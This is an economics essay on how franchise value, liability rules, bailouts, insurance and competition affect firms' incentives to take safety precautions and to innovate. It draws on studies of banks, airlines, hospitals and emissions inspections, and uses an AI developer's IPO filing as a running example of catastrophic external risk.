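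## Losses that fall on other people

A bank failure can hurt borrowers, suppliers and other banks that had no part in the decisions behind it. Economists call harm external when a firm causes it to others and does not pay for it. Franchise value gives owners no reason to limit external harm, as Klausner's three strategies showed.

### Two tests for a safety measure

A firm that looks only at its own profits will buy a safety measure if

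cost < reduction in the chance of disaster × what the firm would lose

Society as a whole should want the measure if

cost < reduction in the chance of disaster × (what the firm would lose + external harm)

Suppose a measure costs $50 billion and removes a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out a franchise worth $1 trillion and cost other people $10 trillion. The measure is worth 1 percent of $1 trillion to the firm, or $10 billion, so the firm declines it. It is worth 1 percent of $11 trillion to everyone together, or $110 billion, which is more than twice its cost. (If rivals would pick up the failed firm's profits, some of the $1 trillion would only change hands, but the measure would still be worth at least $100 billion.)

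Although the numbers are invented, a company of that size is realistic. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, investors may soon value Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, at more than $1 trillion.

The franchise still gives the firm some reason to be careful in this example, since the firm would pay up to $10 billion to remove the risk. But the franchise would have to be worth more than $5 trillion before the firm would pay $50 billion. If a government raised its value that far by restricting competition, customers would pay another $4 trillion in higher prices. Paying for the $50 billion safety measure through taxes would cost them far less.

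The gap between what a safety measure is worth to a firm's owners and what it is worth to other people is wider when the measure limits a disaster without preventing it. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of harm to people outside the firm. A $1 billion emergency plan that would halve that harm but could not save the firm is worth $50 billion to those people and nothing to the owners. A firm may also release a risky product too early, because it bears only part of the harm that waiting would avoid.

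With smaller accidents, the firm may lose more than its victims do. A faulty product that does $5 billion of damage might drive away customers worth $20 billion to the firm, so the firm would have more than enough reason to prevent it. Franchise value therefore protects better against ordinary accidents than against catastrophes.

### When a firm cannot pay for the damage

Courts can order a firm to pay for the harm it causes, which makes that harm the firm's own loss. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

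How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose an accident would cost its victims 100, and a precaution that costs 6 would cut the chance of one from 20 percent to 10 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it saves the victims 10 on average. The table shows how much the precaution reduces the firm's expected damages if proper care requires it.

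| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the firm take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | Under both rules |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | Only under negligence |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | Under neither rule |

The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because a careful firm escapes liability altogether, while under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. Shavell proves that a negligence rule can produce the right level of care even when a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it might do, though not when its assets are very small. The rule works only if the court can tell what proper care is, which may be hard with a new technology. Careful firms also don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they may take on too many risky activities.

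Damages change a firm's behaviour most when the firm would otherwise survive the accident with its profits intact. If the accident destroys the business anyway, little is left for victims to claim. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. That would cover about 1.3 percent of a $10 trillion loss, and victims might have to share it with the company's other creditors. A firm can also put assets out of victims' reach, for instance by moving its most dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns little.

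### When the government rescues the owners

Owners have less fear of losing the franchise when a rescue is likely, as at banks that are too big to fail. If they had an even chance of being rescued with the whole franchise intact, the $50 billion measure would be worth half as much to them, or $5 billion.

A government's promise not to rescue firms is hard to keep. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) models firms in general, not just banks. In the model, the prospect of a costly bankruptcy motivates managers to do their jobs well, so a government that could commit in advance would let firms go bankrupt. But once a firm is in trouble, its managers have already made their choices, and the government would rather avoid the cost of bankruptcy by rescuing it.

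A small firm may also expect a rescue if many others fail at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows this for banks. When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it. When many fail, the survivors cannot afford to buy them all, and outside buyers would run them less well, so the regulator finds it cheaper to bail some of them out. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make the same investments, so that they would fail together.

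Suppose two banks can each lend to one of two industries, and each industry has an independent 20 percent chance of collapse. If the banks lend to different industries, both fail only 4 percent of the time. If they lend to the same one, both fail 20 percent of the time, although neither bank is any riskier by itself. If one bank fails alone, its owners get nothing and the other bank profits by buying it cheaply. If both fail, the regulator rescues both and leaves the owners something. Lending to the same industry makes a joint rescue 16 percentage points more likely, but it removes each bank's 16 percent chance of buying a failed rival. The banks will therefore choose the same industry if their owners expect to get more from a rescue than from buying a rival.

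The regulator could prevent this by taking most of the shares in any bank it rescues. But owners left with too small a share of the profits may prefer bad projects that benefit them in other ways, which limits how many shares the regulator can take. If it cannot take enough, it would have to threaten to close both banks, and the banks know it would not want to close them.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger reason than big ones to copy other banks. A big bank can buy a small one that fails, and would be rescued even if it failed alone, while a small bank usually cannot afford to buy a big one. They cite research finding that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982. The regional banks may also have copied the large ones to protect their managers' reputations, since a manager who makes the same mistake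 as everyone else attracts less blame.

This danger depends on rescues, so it would arise in another industry only if the government were unwilling to let all of that industry's main firms close. Even then, a rescue need not benefit the owners, since the government could take over the firm, as Suarez suggested for banks.

### Bankers who had more to lose

If owners take too much risk because they can lose only what they put in, making them liable for more should make them more careful. American bank regulation provided a test of this for more than a century. From 1817, most American banks had double liability, under which the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. Some states instead gave the banks they regulated ordinary limited liability, also called single liability.

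*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with single liability got into trouble 29 percent more often than those with double liability. They were 20 percent more likely to close for good and 69 percent more likely to be taken over, a common fate for troubled banks. The result held after accounting for how nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, fared in the same states.

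Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so it could not have helped the bank survive. The difference must have come from how people behaved, and those people may have included depositors as well as owners. In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) point out that double liability also protected depositors, who then had less reason to watch their bank or to run from it. They compared banks in New York, which imposed double liability on state banks, with banks in New Jersey, which did not. Before the Depression, they found no sign that double liability led banks to hold more cash or capital. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months.

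Some of the 29 percent may therefore reflect calmer depositors. Aldunate and colleagues instead interpret the withdrawals as a sign that single-liability banks were in worse shape. They too found no difference in debt or cash between the two kinds of bank before the Depression, so they suspect that the extra risk was in the loans, or that owners took long-shot risks after the first losses in the hope of saving their banks. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk-taking in earlier decades but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

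Evidence from nineteenth-century New England is easier to interpret because it concerns the managers themselves. Most bank managers were also large shareholders, so double liability put their own households at risk. Creditors could originally claim a wife's property too, but new laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers could therefore face different losses because one had married earlier. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have been younger and bolder anyway, but that would not explain why the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen most.

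These studies suggest that personal exposure makes bankers more careful, but they do not show that it is enough when the harm to other people is very large. If the owners of the trillion-dollar firm had to pay another $1 trillion when it failed, the safety measure would be worth $20 billion to them, which is still less than it costs. Aldunate (2021), summarizing the Depression research in a post also called *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, suspects that double liability worked mainly because managers owned so many of the shares. Most shareholders of a large company today have little say in how it is run.

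Making managers personally liable avoids that difficulty, and a manager who faces ruin may be careful even if the sum is tiny compared with the harm. One proposal is to make bank executives return past bonuses when their bank does badly. Koudijs said in an interview that it is unclear how much liability to impose, since too much might discourage healthy risks (Waikar 2018, *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*). Double liability ended soon after 1933. During the Depression, it had forced shareholders who were already in financial trouble to pay for failures that many of them had no part in causing, and the resentment helped bring about its repeal.

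### Reputation, insurance and safety rules

A firm that causes harm can lose profits through damage to its reputation, even if no one sues. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic tells investors in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business. But a bad reputation hurts a firm by reducing its future profits, so the loss cannot exceed the value of its franchise. Reputation is also a weak deterrent if the people harmed are not customers, or if customers cannot tell which firm was responsible. And if the public blames the whole industry, rivals that did nothing wrong lose business too.

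Insurance can go further, because an insurer may be able to pay claims that the firm can't. A firm required to insure against the whole $10 trillion would face a premium of about $100 billion for a 1 percent risk. If the safety measure made that premium unnecessary, the firm would save money by spending $50 billion on it. But few firms would choose to buy this much cover, because part of the premium would pay for losses they couldn't have covered anyway. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on such losses.

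Compulsory insurance also depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot judge how well the utility trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium, so the utility has less reason to pay for it than if its own $200 million were at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requirements of either kind can shut out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. For instance, a chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000, which its owner could easily pay, but the owner might not have the millions that a serious accident would cost.

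Insurers can run out of money too. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No lawsuit or insurance payment could make up for human extinction. The owners would be among the victims, and models of technological races often assume that a catastrophe harms every competitor. But an owner who cares only about his own survival still ignores almost all of the harm.

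Where the threat of damages is too weak, the law has other ways to make firms careful. Shavell suggests threatening managers with prison, which can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages, though it is costly for society to impose. He also suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who have assets and some control over the firm. A regulator can also require the $50 billion measure beforehand, which works even if the firm could never pay for the harm. But the regulator has to know which measures to require. A firm that complies also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still go ahead with projects that would not be worthwhile if it had to pay for all the harm they might do.

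## Competition and the incentive to innovate

Rents give a firm something to lose, but they may also pay for research, which is a common defence of market power outside banking. Joseph Schumpeter made this case in 1942. According to Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, Schumpeter thought that large firms had more reason and more means than small ones to invest in research, and that the prospect of temporary market power drew firms to do so. He did not admire monopolies that never face a challenger.

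The argument that monopoly profits give firms the means to innovate is weaker than it was in 1942 because, as Shapiro notes, an inventor with no rents can now often raise money from venture capital funds and other investors. But it still has some force. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, points out that insurance against a failed research project would leave the researchers with little reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer.

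Arrow showed that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much an invention would add to the rents it already earns. A firm with no rents today can hope for a large gain, while a firm that already earns large rents may expect an invention to add little.

### A process that cuts costs from 60 to 50

Suppose buyers demand 100 − P units of a product at price P. Each unit costs 60 to make, and a new process would lower the cost to 50. With the old process, a monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80. It sells 20 units and earns 20 on each, for a profit of 400. With the new process, it charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 625. The invention is worth only 225 to the monopolist, because the 625 replaces the 400 it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

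Now suppose many firms make the product and competition holds the price at 60. Together they sell 40 units and earn no rent. Someone who invents and patents the new process can license it to all of them for 10 a unit, which leaves their cost per unit, including the fee, at 60. They still sell 40 units, and the inventor collects 400.

Society could gain slightly more than that, 450 in total. If the price fell to 50, buyers would save 10 on each of the 40 units they already buy, and they would buy another 10 units that together are worth 50 more to them than they cost to make. Research costing 300 would therefore go ahead in the competitive industry but not under the monopolist. Research costing 420 would not go ahead in either case, although society would gain from it.

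The difference between the two industries depends on the size of the invention. A process that saved only 1 a unit would be worth 40 to the inventor in the competitive industry and about 20 to the monopolist. One that cut the cost to 10 would be worth 2,025 to the inventor and 1,625 to the monopolist. In that case the inventor would earn most by setting a licence fee that brought the price to 55, the monopoly price. But the inventor would capture only 2,025 of the 3,250 that society could gain, compared with 400 of 450 for an invention that saved 10 a unit. Arrow suggests, tentatively, that markets are biased against major inventions.

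Arrow assumes that the monopolist is fully protected from entry and that nobody else can invent the process. He regards a temporary monopoly, which a newcomer with a better idea could end, as closer to competition. In his competitive case, the inventor can collect royalties from the whole industry. Without a patent, a firm that sells 2 of the 40 units and cannot expand would save only 20 by inventing the process, compared with the monopolist's gain of 225. Gilbert (2006) surveys the theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors have exclusive rights and generally weakens it when they do not.

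*Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product, so that a monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer. The monopolist can sell the new product alongside the old one and charge more to the customers who value the improvement most, while the newcomer has only the new product and must compete with the old one.

### When a rival could invent it first

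Gilbert and Newbery changed Arrow's assumptions in 1982 by letting an outsider compete for the patent. In their model, the firm that spends more on research always wins it. If the outsider wins the patent in the example, it can charge just under 60, take all 40 sales and earn 400, while the old monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the market to itself and earns 625. The table compares each firm's profit with and without the invention.

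| Firm | Profit with the invention | Profit without it | What the invention is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that nobody can challenge | 625 | 400 | 225 |
| Inventor licensing to a competitive industry | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Monopolist that would lose the market to an entrant | 625 | 0 | 625 |
| The entrant | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The threatened monopolist will outbid the entrant, because two competing firms would earn less in total than one firm earns alone. Its present profit of 400 no longer weakens its incentive to innovate, because it will lose that profit unless it wins the patent. Economists call this pre-emption, and it could keep the same firm in charge of a market through successive inventions.

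Gilbert lists the conditions this result needs. For example, the entrant must have no other way into the market and must be unable to sell its patent to the monopolist. Suppose the entrant could sell the patent after winning it. The monopolist would earn 625 with the patent and the entrant 400, so they would have 225 to share. If they split it evenly, the entrant would end up with 512.5 and the monopolist with 112.5. The entrant would therefore spend up to 512.5 on research. The monopolist would spend up to the same amount, since winning would earn it 625 instead of 112.5, so it would no longer have an advantage.

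A larger objection is that spending the most does not guarantee a discovery. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated discovery as uncertain and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger, so it usually loses the patent. A simplified version of the example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose each firm's rival has some chance of making the same discovery, and a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both do. If the rival's chance is 20 percent, a discovery is worth 0.8 × 225 + 0.2 × 312.5 = 242.5 to the monopolist and 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = 360 to the entrant. The monopolist will probably keep its existing profit of 400 without a discovery, so Arrow's replacement effect dominates. If the rival's chance is 80 percent, a discovery is worth 295 to the monopolist and 240 to the entrant, and pre-emption dominates. A discovery is worth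 the same to both firms when the chance is about 61 percent.

The monopolist loses this advantage if the invention makes the old process useless. If the invention cut the cost to 10, an entrant would earn the same 2,025 as the monopolist, so the entrant would have a stronger incentive to pursue it whenever there was any chance that neither would otherwise discover it. Gilbert adds that an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as its challenger when the old and new technologies are close substitutes, even if discovery is uncertain.

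Past research can also give a firm a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes earlier models in which discovery involves no luck and even a tiny advantage lets the leading firm pre-empt its rivals and behave like a monopolist. If luck matters, a follower still has a reason to compete.

The evidence on incumbents is mixed. Kiedaisch cites research showing that firms among the top 200 American research spenders in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003. This may be the result of pre-emption, or some firms may just be better at research. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several studies in which challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than incumbents.

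### Close rivals and laggards

Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. Competition can reduce either amount. Suppose a secure monopolist earns 400 without an invention and 625 with it, so the invention is worth 225 to it. If competition cut the 400 to 100 and left the 625 unchanged, the invention would be worth 525. If competition instead cut the 625 to 425, for instance because others copied the process, the invention would be worth only 25.

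Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built both possibilities into one model. Every industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. A leader one step ahead earns a good profit and the laggard earns nothing. Firms that are level may collude to keep prices up, and more competition means they collude less. A leader does no research, because if it took another step, the laggard would automatically copy the previous one.

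Competition makes level firms do more research, since they earn little until one of them pulls ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. It makes laggards do less, because a laggard that catches up only joins a level contest that pays badly. They call this the Schumpeterian effect. If π is the leader's profit, Δ is the share of that profit that a level firm stands to gain by pulling ahead, and h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying alone, the research rates are:

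level firm: n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard: m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

The table gives the results when the leader's profit is half of the industry's sales and h = 0.3. Each rate is the average number of steps forward per period. The last column is the total number of steps by both kinds of firm, including those that laggards take by copying.

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of industry sales | Research rate, level firm | Research rate, laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Steps forward in the industry |
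|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (full collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 12.5% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (full competition) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Progress rises and then falls as competition increases, which gives the inverted U of the paper's subtitle. When firms collude, they are level much of the time, so more competition mainly makes level firms innovate faster to escape it. When competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead, and the industry spends most of its time with a laggard that has little incentive to catch up. In this example, the fastest progress is only about 2 percent above the slowest. The inverted U also depends on copying. With h at 0.1, progress would fall throughout as competition increased, and with h at 0.5 it would rise throughout.

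### The British patent data

Aghion and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, grouped into 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents, and competition by one minus the average profit margin. Because some industries always patent more than others, they compared each industry mainly with itself over time.

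Patenting was highest when the average margin was about 5 percent of sales. Their estimates imply that an industry with a margin of 10 percent would produce about 36 percent fewer patents than at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44 percent fewer. The estimated hump is therefore much steeper than the one in the worked example.

A successful inventor may earn a higher margin because of its patents, which would make innovation look like the result of weak competition. So the economists used changes in competition that had little to do with any industry's inventiveness, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and the remedies that followed British monopoly investigations. The curve barely changed. As the model also predicted, the technological gap between firms was wider in more competitive industries, and the hump was steeper in industries whose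 firms were technologically close. When the economists measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant in a much smaller sample. The sample was smaller because British firms did not have to report research spending before 1990.

### How well the inverted U has held up

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the exercise with American manufacturers, using exchange rates to isolate changes in competition. When the dollar rises, foreign goods become cheaper and American firms face stronger rivals, regardless of how much those firms innovate. Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patents instead of a hump. In Aghion and colleagues' model, this could happen if American industries had more laggards and fewer close rivals than British ones. But policymakers cannot assume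 that the British peak of 5 percent applies in other countries.

The British result attracted new attention in October 2025, when Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, two of its five authors, shared the Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, Gelman (2025) objected that the researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere even if the real effect only levels off. The fitted curve also seemed too low for the most competitive industries. In December, in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman reported that the inverted U held up but was sensitive to the assumption that every industry has the same curve.

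That assumption matters because the industries could differ. If patents rise with competition in a high-margin industry and fall with competition in a low-margin one, a single curve fitted to both would have a hump, although neither industry has one. Aghion and colleagues looked at the four most innovative industries separately and found all or part of an inverted U in each, but a part could be just a rising or falling line.

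The data also provide little evidence about monopoly because, as Shapiro notes, the margins in the study mostly lie between zero and 10 percent. The monopolist in the cost-reduction example has a Lerner index of 0.25, or a 25 percent margin, before the invention. The Sling, a website on competition policy, interprets the left side of the curve as showing that innovation declines when industries become monopolised. Arrow's argument supports that view better than extending the curve far beyond its data.

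Others have drawn different policy conclusions from the same work. Kappos (2026), in *The Nobel Prize winners have a lesson for us all*, quotes a finding by two of the laureates that competition and patent protection can complement each other, and concludes that governments should strengthen patents. Kappos helps to lead the Council for Innovation Promotion, which is not neutral on this question. Boldrin, Correa Allamand and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation*, reviewed the evidence on patents and concluded that they hold innovation back. The view in the title of Albrecht (2025), *Contestability matters more than concentration*, is close to Shapiro's.

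### What Shapiro keeps from both sides

Shapiro thinks that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and that much of the apparent conflict comes from loose use of the word "competition". Theorists often use it to mean that products are close substitutes or that rivals copy quickly. Their finding that competition discourages innovation may show only that inventors lose interest if everyone can copy them. Empirical researchers have often measured competition by concentration, although a successful inventor may come to dominate a market in which firms had competed fiercely to innovate. Shapiro says that an older claim, that research is most intense in moderately concentrated industries, has not held up well when researchers allow for differences in technology.

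Shapiro proposes three principles. Firms innovate more when they can win or protect profitable sales by serving customers better, which he calls contestability. They also innovate more when they can keep a larger share of the value they create, and when they can combine assets that work better together. Arrow's secure monopolist lacks contestability because nobody can take its sales. An inventor keeps none of the value of a new process if rivals copy it immediately.

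Shapiro applies this to the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms working on enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The Federal Trade Commission reviewed the merger in 2003 and 2004 and let it stand, partly because its chairman saw no established general link between competition and innovation. Shapiro agrees that no simple link holds across all industries, but he argues that a merger between the only two firms in a line of research probably reduces their effort, and that they should have to show an offsetting benefit.

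His reading of the evidence depends partly on counting ordinary efficiency improvements as innovation. For instance, he cites research showing that concrete producers were more productive in areas where they were packed closely together. Another study, of more than 700 medium-sized firms, found poor management more often where competition was weak. These results are more consistent than those on patents, but they provide less evidence about inventions that need years of costly research.

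### Faster is not the same as more careful

These studies measure patents, research spending and productivity. A patent counts the same whether its owner tests the product for a week or for a year, and the firms in Aghion and colleagues' model cannot cause an accident by moving too fast. A regulator therefore cannot use the inverted U to work out how much competition produces the most care. The inverted U also doesn't show whether safety research, which may bring its owner little profit, follows the same pattern as other research.

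The incentive that speeds up invention in a competitive industry may also discourage testing. Suppose that the profits in the cost-reduction example are yearly, and that testing the new process would delay it by three months. The delay costs the secure monopolist a quarter of 225, or about 56, and the inventor in the competitive industry a quarter of 400, or 100. If the test is worth 80 to either of them in accidents avoided, only the monopolist will test. The delay costs more if a rival might patent the process during those three months, which raises the separate problem of races with a risk of disaster.

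Franchise value and the replacement effect both make a firm with a secure rent more cautious, since it has more to lose from failing and is slow to replace what already pays. But if a government guaranteed a firm 400 a year whether or not it invented anything, the firm would have more reason to stay open and no more reason to invent. Its incentive to invent would rise only if the invention itself earned a larger reward.

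## Competition and safety in airlines, hospitals, inspections and credit ratings

Economists have also studied competition in industries where carelessness can kill people or lose them their savings. In theory, competition leads firms to offer more of whatever wins customers. More rivals should therefore improve quality when buyers can judge it, because a firm that neglects it loses customers. If buyers cannot judge quality, price competition gives firms a reason to cut it. In some markets, buyers know what they are getting and prefer something that harms other people, such as an inspector who overlooks faults, and more rivals should make one easier to find.

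### Airline profits and accidents

Passengers can compare fares, but few can judge how well an airline maintains its aircraft or trains its pilots. In a chapter on airline competition, Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of a flight but notes that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether 35 large American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using data from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. Using the earlier margin avoids confusing cause and effect, since an accident can itself reduce profits.

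Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had on average a 7.4 percent lower accident rate the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. The link therefore doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

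The link was strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, where the same difference in margin went with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. Among the six largest airlines, Rose found no clear link. Accidents are so rare that this difference between large and small airlines could be due to chance, but reports of less serious incidents showed a similar pattern.

These results best fit the explanation that profits give airlines money to spend on safety. Small airlines probably find it harder to borrow, so a bad year may lead them to put off training or maintenance. Rose's data cannot rule out other explanations, such as gambling for resurrection at nearly bankrupt airlines. One year's margin is also a poor measure of franchise value.

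The study's main limitation here is that it tests the effect of profits, not competition. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and in a separate review Rose describes the fear that the airlines' good safety record had depended on regulation. The 1990 study found no rise in accident risk after deregulation, and Rose drew no conclusion for or against the policy.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline beat or missed its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. This may be because managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would let them reach the goal. If so, an airline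 whose profits rose from far below its goal to just below it could become more dangerous.

### Hospitals that compete at fixed prices

When a government fixes the price of each treatment, hospitals cannot compete by charging less. Suppose a hospital receives £3,000 for an operation that costs it £2,500. Better nursing that costs £100,000 a year would pay for itself if it attracted 200 more patients a year. A hospital with rivals nearby might win those patients from them, but one that already treats everyone in the area could not.

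Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals mostly at prices set by the government. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) describes the best-known study of hospital competition under Medicare, by Kessler and McClellan (2000). It found that heart attack patients were more likely to die in markets where a few hospitals treated most patients. The death rate within a year was an estimated 3.37 percentage points lower in the least concentrated quarter of markets than in the most concentrated quarter. The American evidence is mixed. A study of the Los Angeles area that used similar methods found more deaths in less concentrated markets, and another study found no effect.

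Gaynor and colleagues studied a reform of England's National Health Service. In 2006 the government required doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and it began to pay hospitals a fixed price for almost every treatment. Local health agencies had previously bargained with hospitals over price and largely determined where patients went. The reform increased competition more for hospitals with many others nearby than for isolated ones, so the economists compared how death rates changed between 2003 and 2007 at 162 hospitals in more and less concentrated markets. They estimated concentration mainly from how far patients lived from each hospital, because a good hospital that attracted everyone would otherwise look like a monopoly.

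Before the reform, heart attack deaths were higher where hospitals had more rivals, but afterwards they were lower there. A 10 percent lower concentration was associated with a 2.46 percent lower death rate. Since about 13.2 percent of these patients died in hospital, that is a third of a percentage point, or roughly one death a year at the average hospital. Deaths from all causes also fell, though by less, and spending did not rise. The economists found no such effect between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, so hospitals in competitive areas do not seem to have been improving faster already.

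Heart attack patients do not choose their hospital, because ambulances take them to the nearest one. Gaynor and colleagues use deaths among these patients as a sign of a hospital's general quality. Patients awaiting planned operations could judge that quality to some extent from their doctors' advice and published information, and better hospitals attracted more of them after the reform. Surveyed patients also said infections mattered to their choice, but competition had no clear effect on the rate of MRSA, a common hospital infection.

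Rents did not lead to safer care here. The hospitals with the fewest rivals had the most secure income, but their death rates rose relative to other hospitals' after the reform. Each extra patient brought in more money, which gave hospitals a reason to improve, but only those with rivals nearby could attract many extra patients.

A commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, objects that routine hospital records may not identify heart attacks reliably or fully account for how ill patients were. For example, if hospitals in competitive areas had begun to record milder cases as heart attacks, their death rates would have fallen without saving anyone. The commentary concludes that competition had at best a marginal benefit. The result may also depend on prices being fixed. Gaynor and colleagues note that theory makes no general prediction when hospitals can compete on price, and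 that studies of such markets have had conflicting results.

### Vehicle inspections and lenient mechanics

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. A driver usually wants the car to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust would prefer an honest test. The state fixes the fee at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. A satisfied customer's repair work is worth far more than the fee, since a car can need over $2,000 of service and repairs a year.

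Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. The test reads the car's computer, but a mechanic can cheat by erasing the faults stored there. Erasing them also sets some of the computer's indicators to unready. The rules allow two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so cheating is easier with the older ones.

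The researchers compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. The table shows their estimates of how much each additional rival changed the pass rate, which averaged 93 percent.

| Group | Change per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
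| Cars from model year 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not statistically different from zero) |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

An extra 0.09 points means that about one in every hundred failing cars passes instead. As Bennett and colleagues expected, the effect appears among cars that are easy to cheat on and drivers who are likely to switch. New stations respond most strongly to rivals, but they are also stricter to begin with. By these estimates, they pass more cars than established stations only when they have at least five rivals nearby.

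In this case rents made the stations less honest because they gave them something to lose. The main threat to a bank's franchise is failure, but for a testing station it is more often dissatisfied customers. The state could also take away a station's licence, but in 2010 it revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly, so they inferred it from pass rates. Stations that test only their owner's vehicles have no competitors, so the estimated effect of neighbouring stations on them should have been close to zero. It was strongly negative, which suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the study did not measure. Newer cars also fail less often, which may explain part of the gap between older and newer models. The effect of each rival is also small compared with the overall level of fraud. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research,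 mostly on an older kind of test, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. Letting drivers choose and pay their own inspector may matter more than the number of inspectors.

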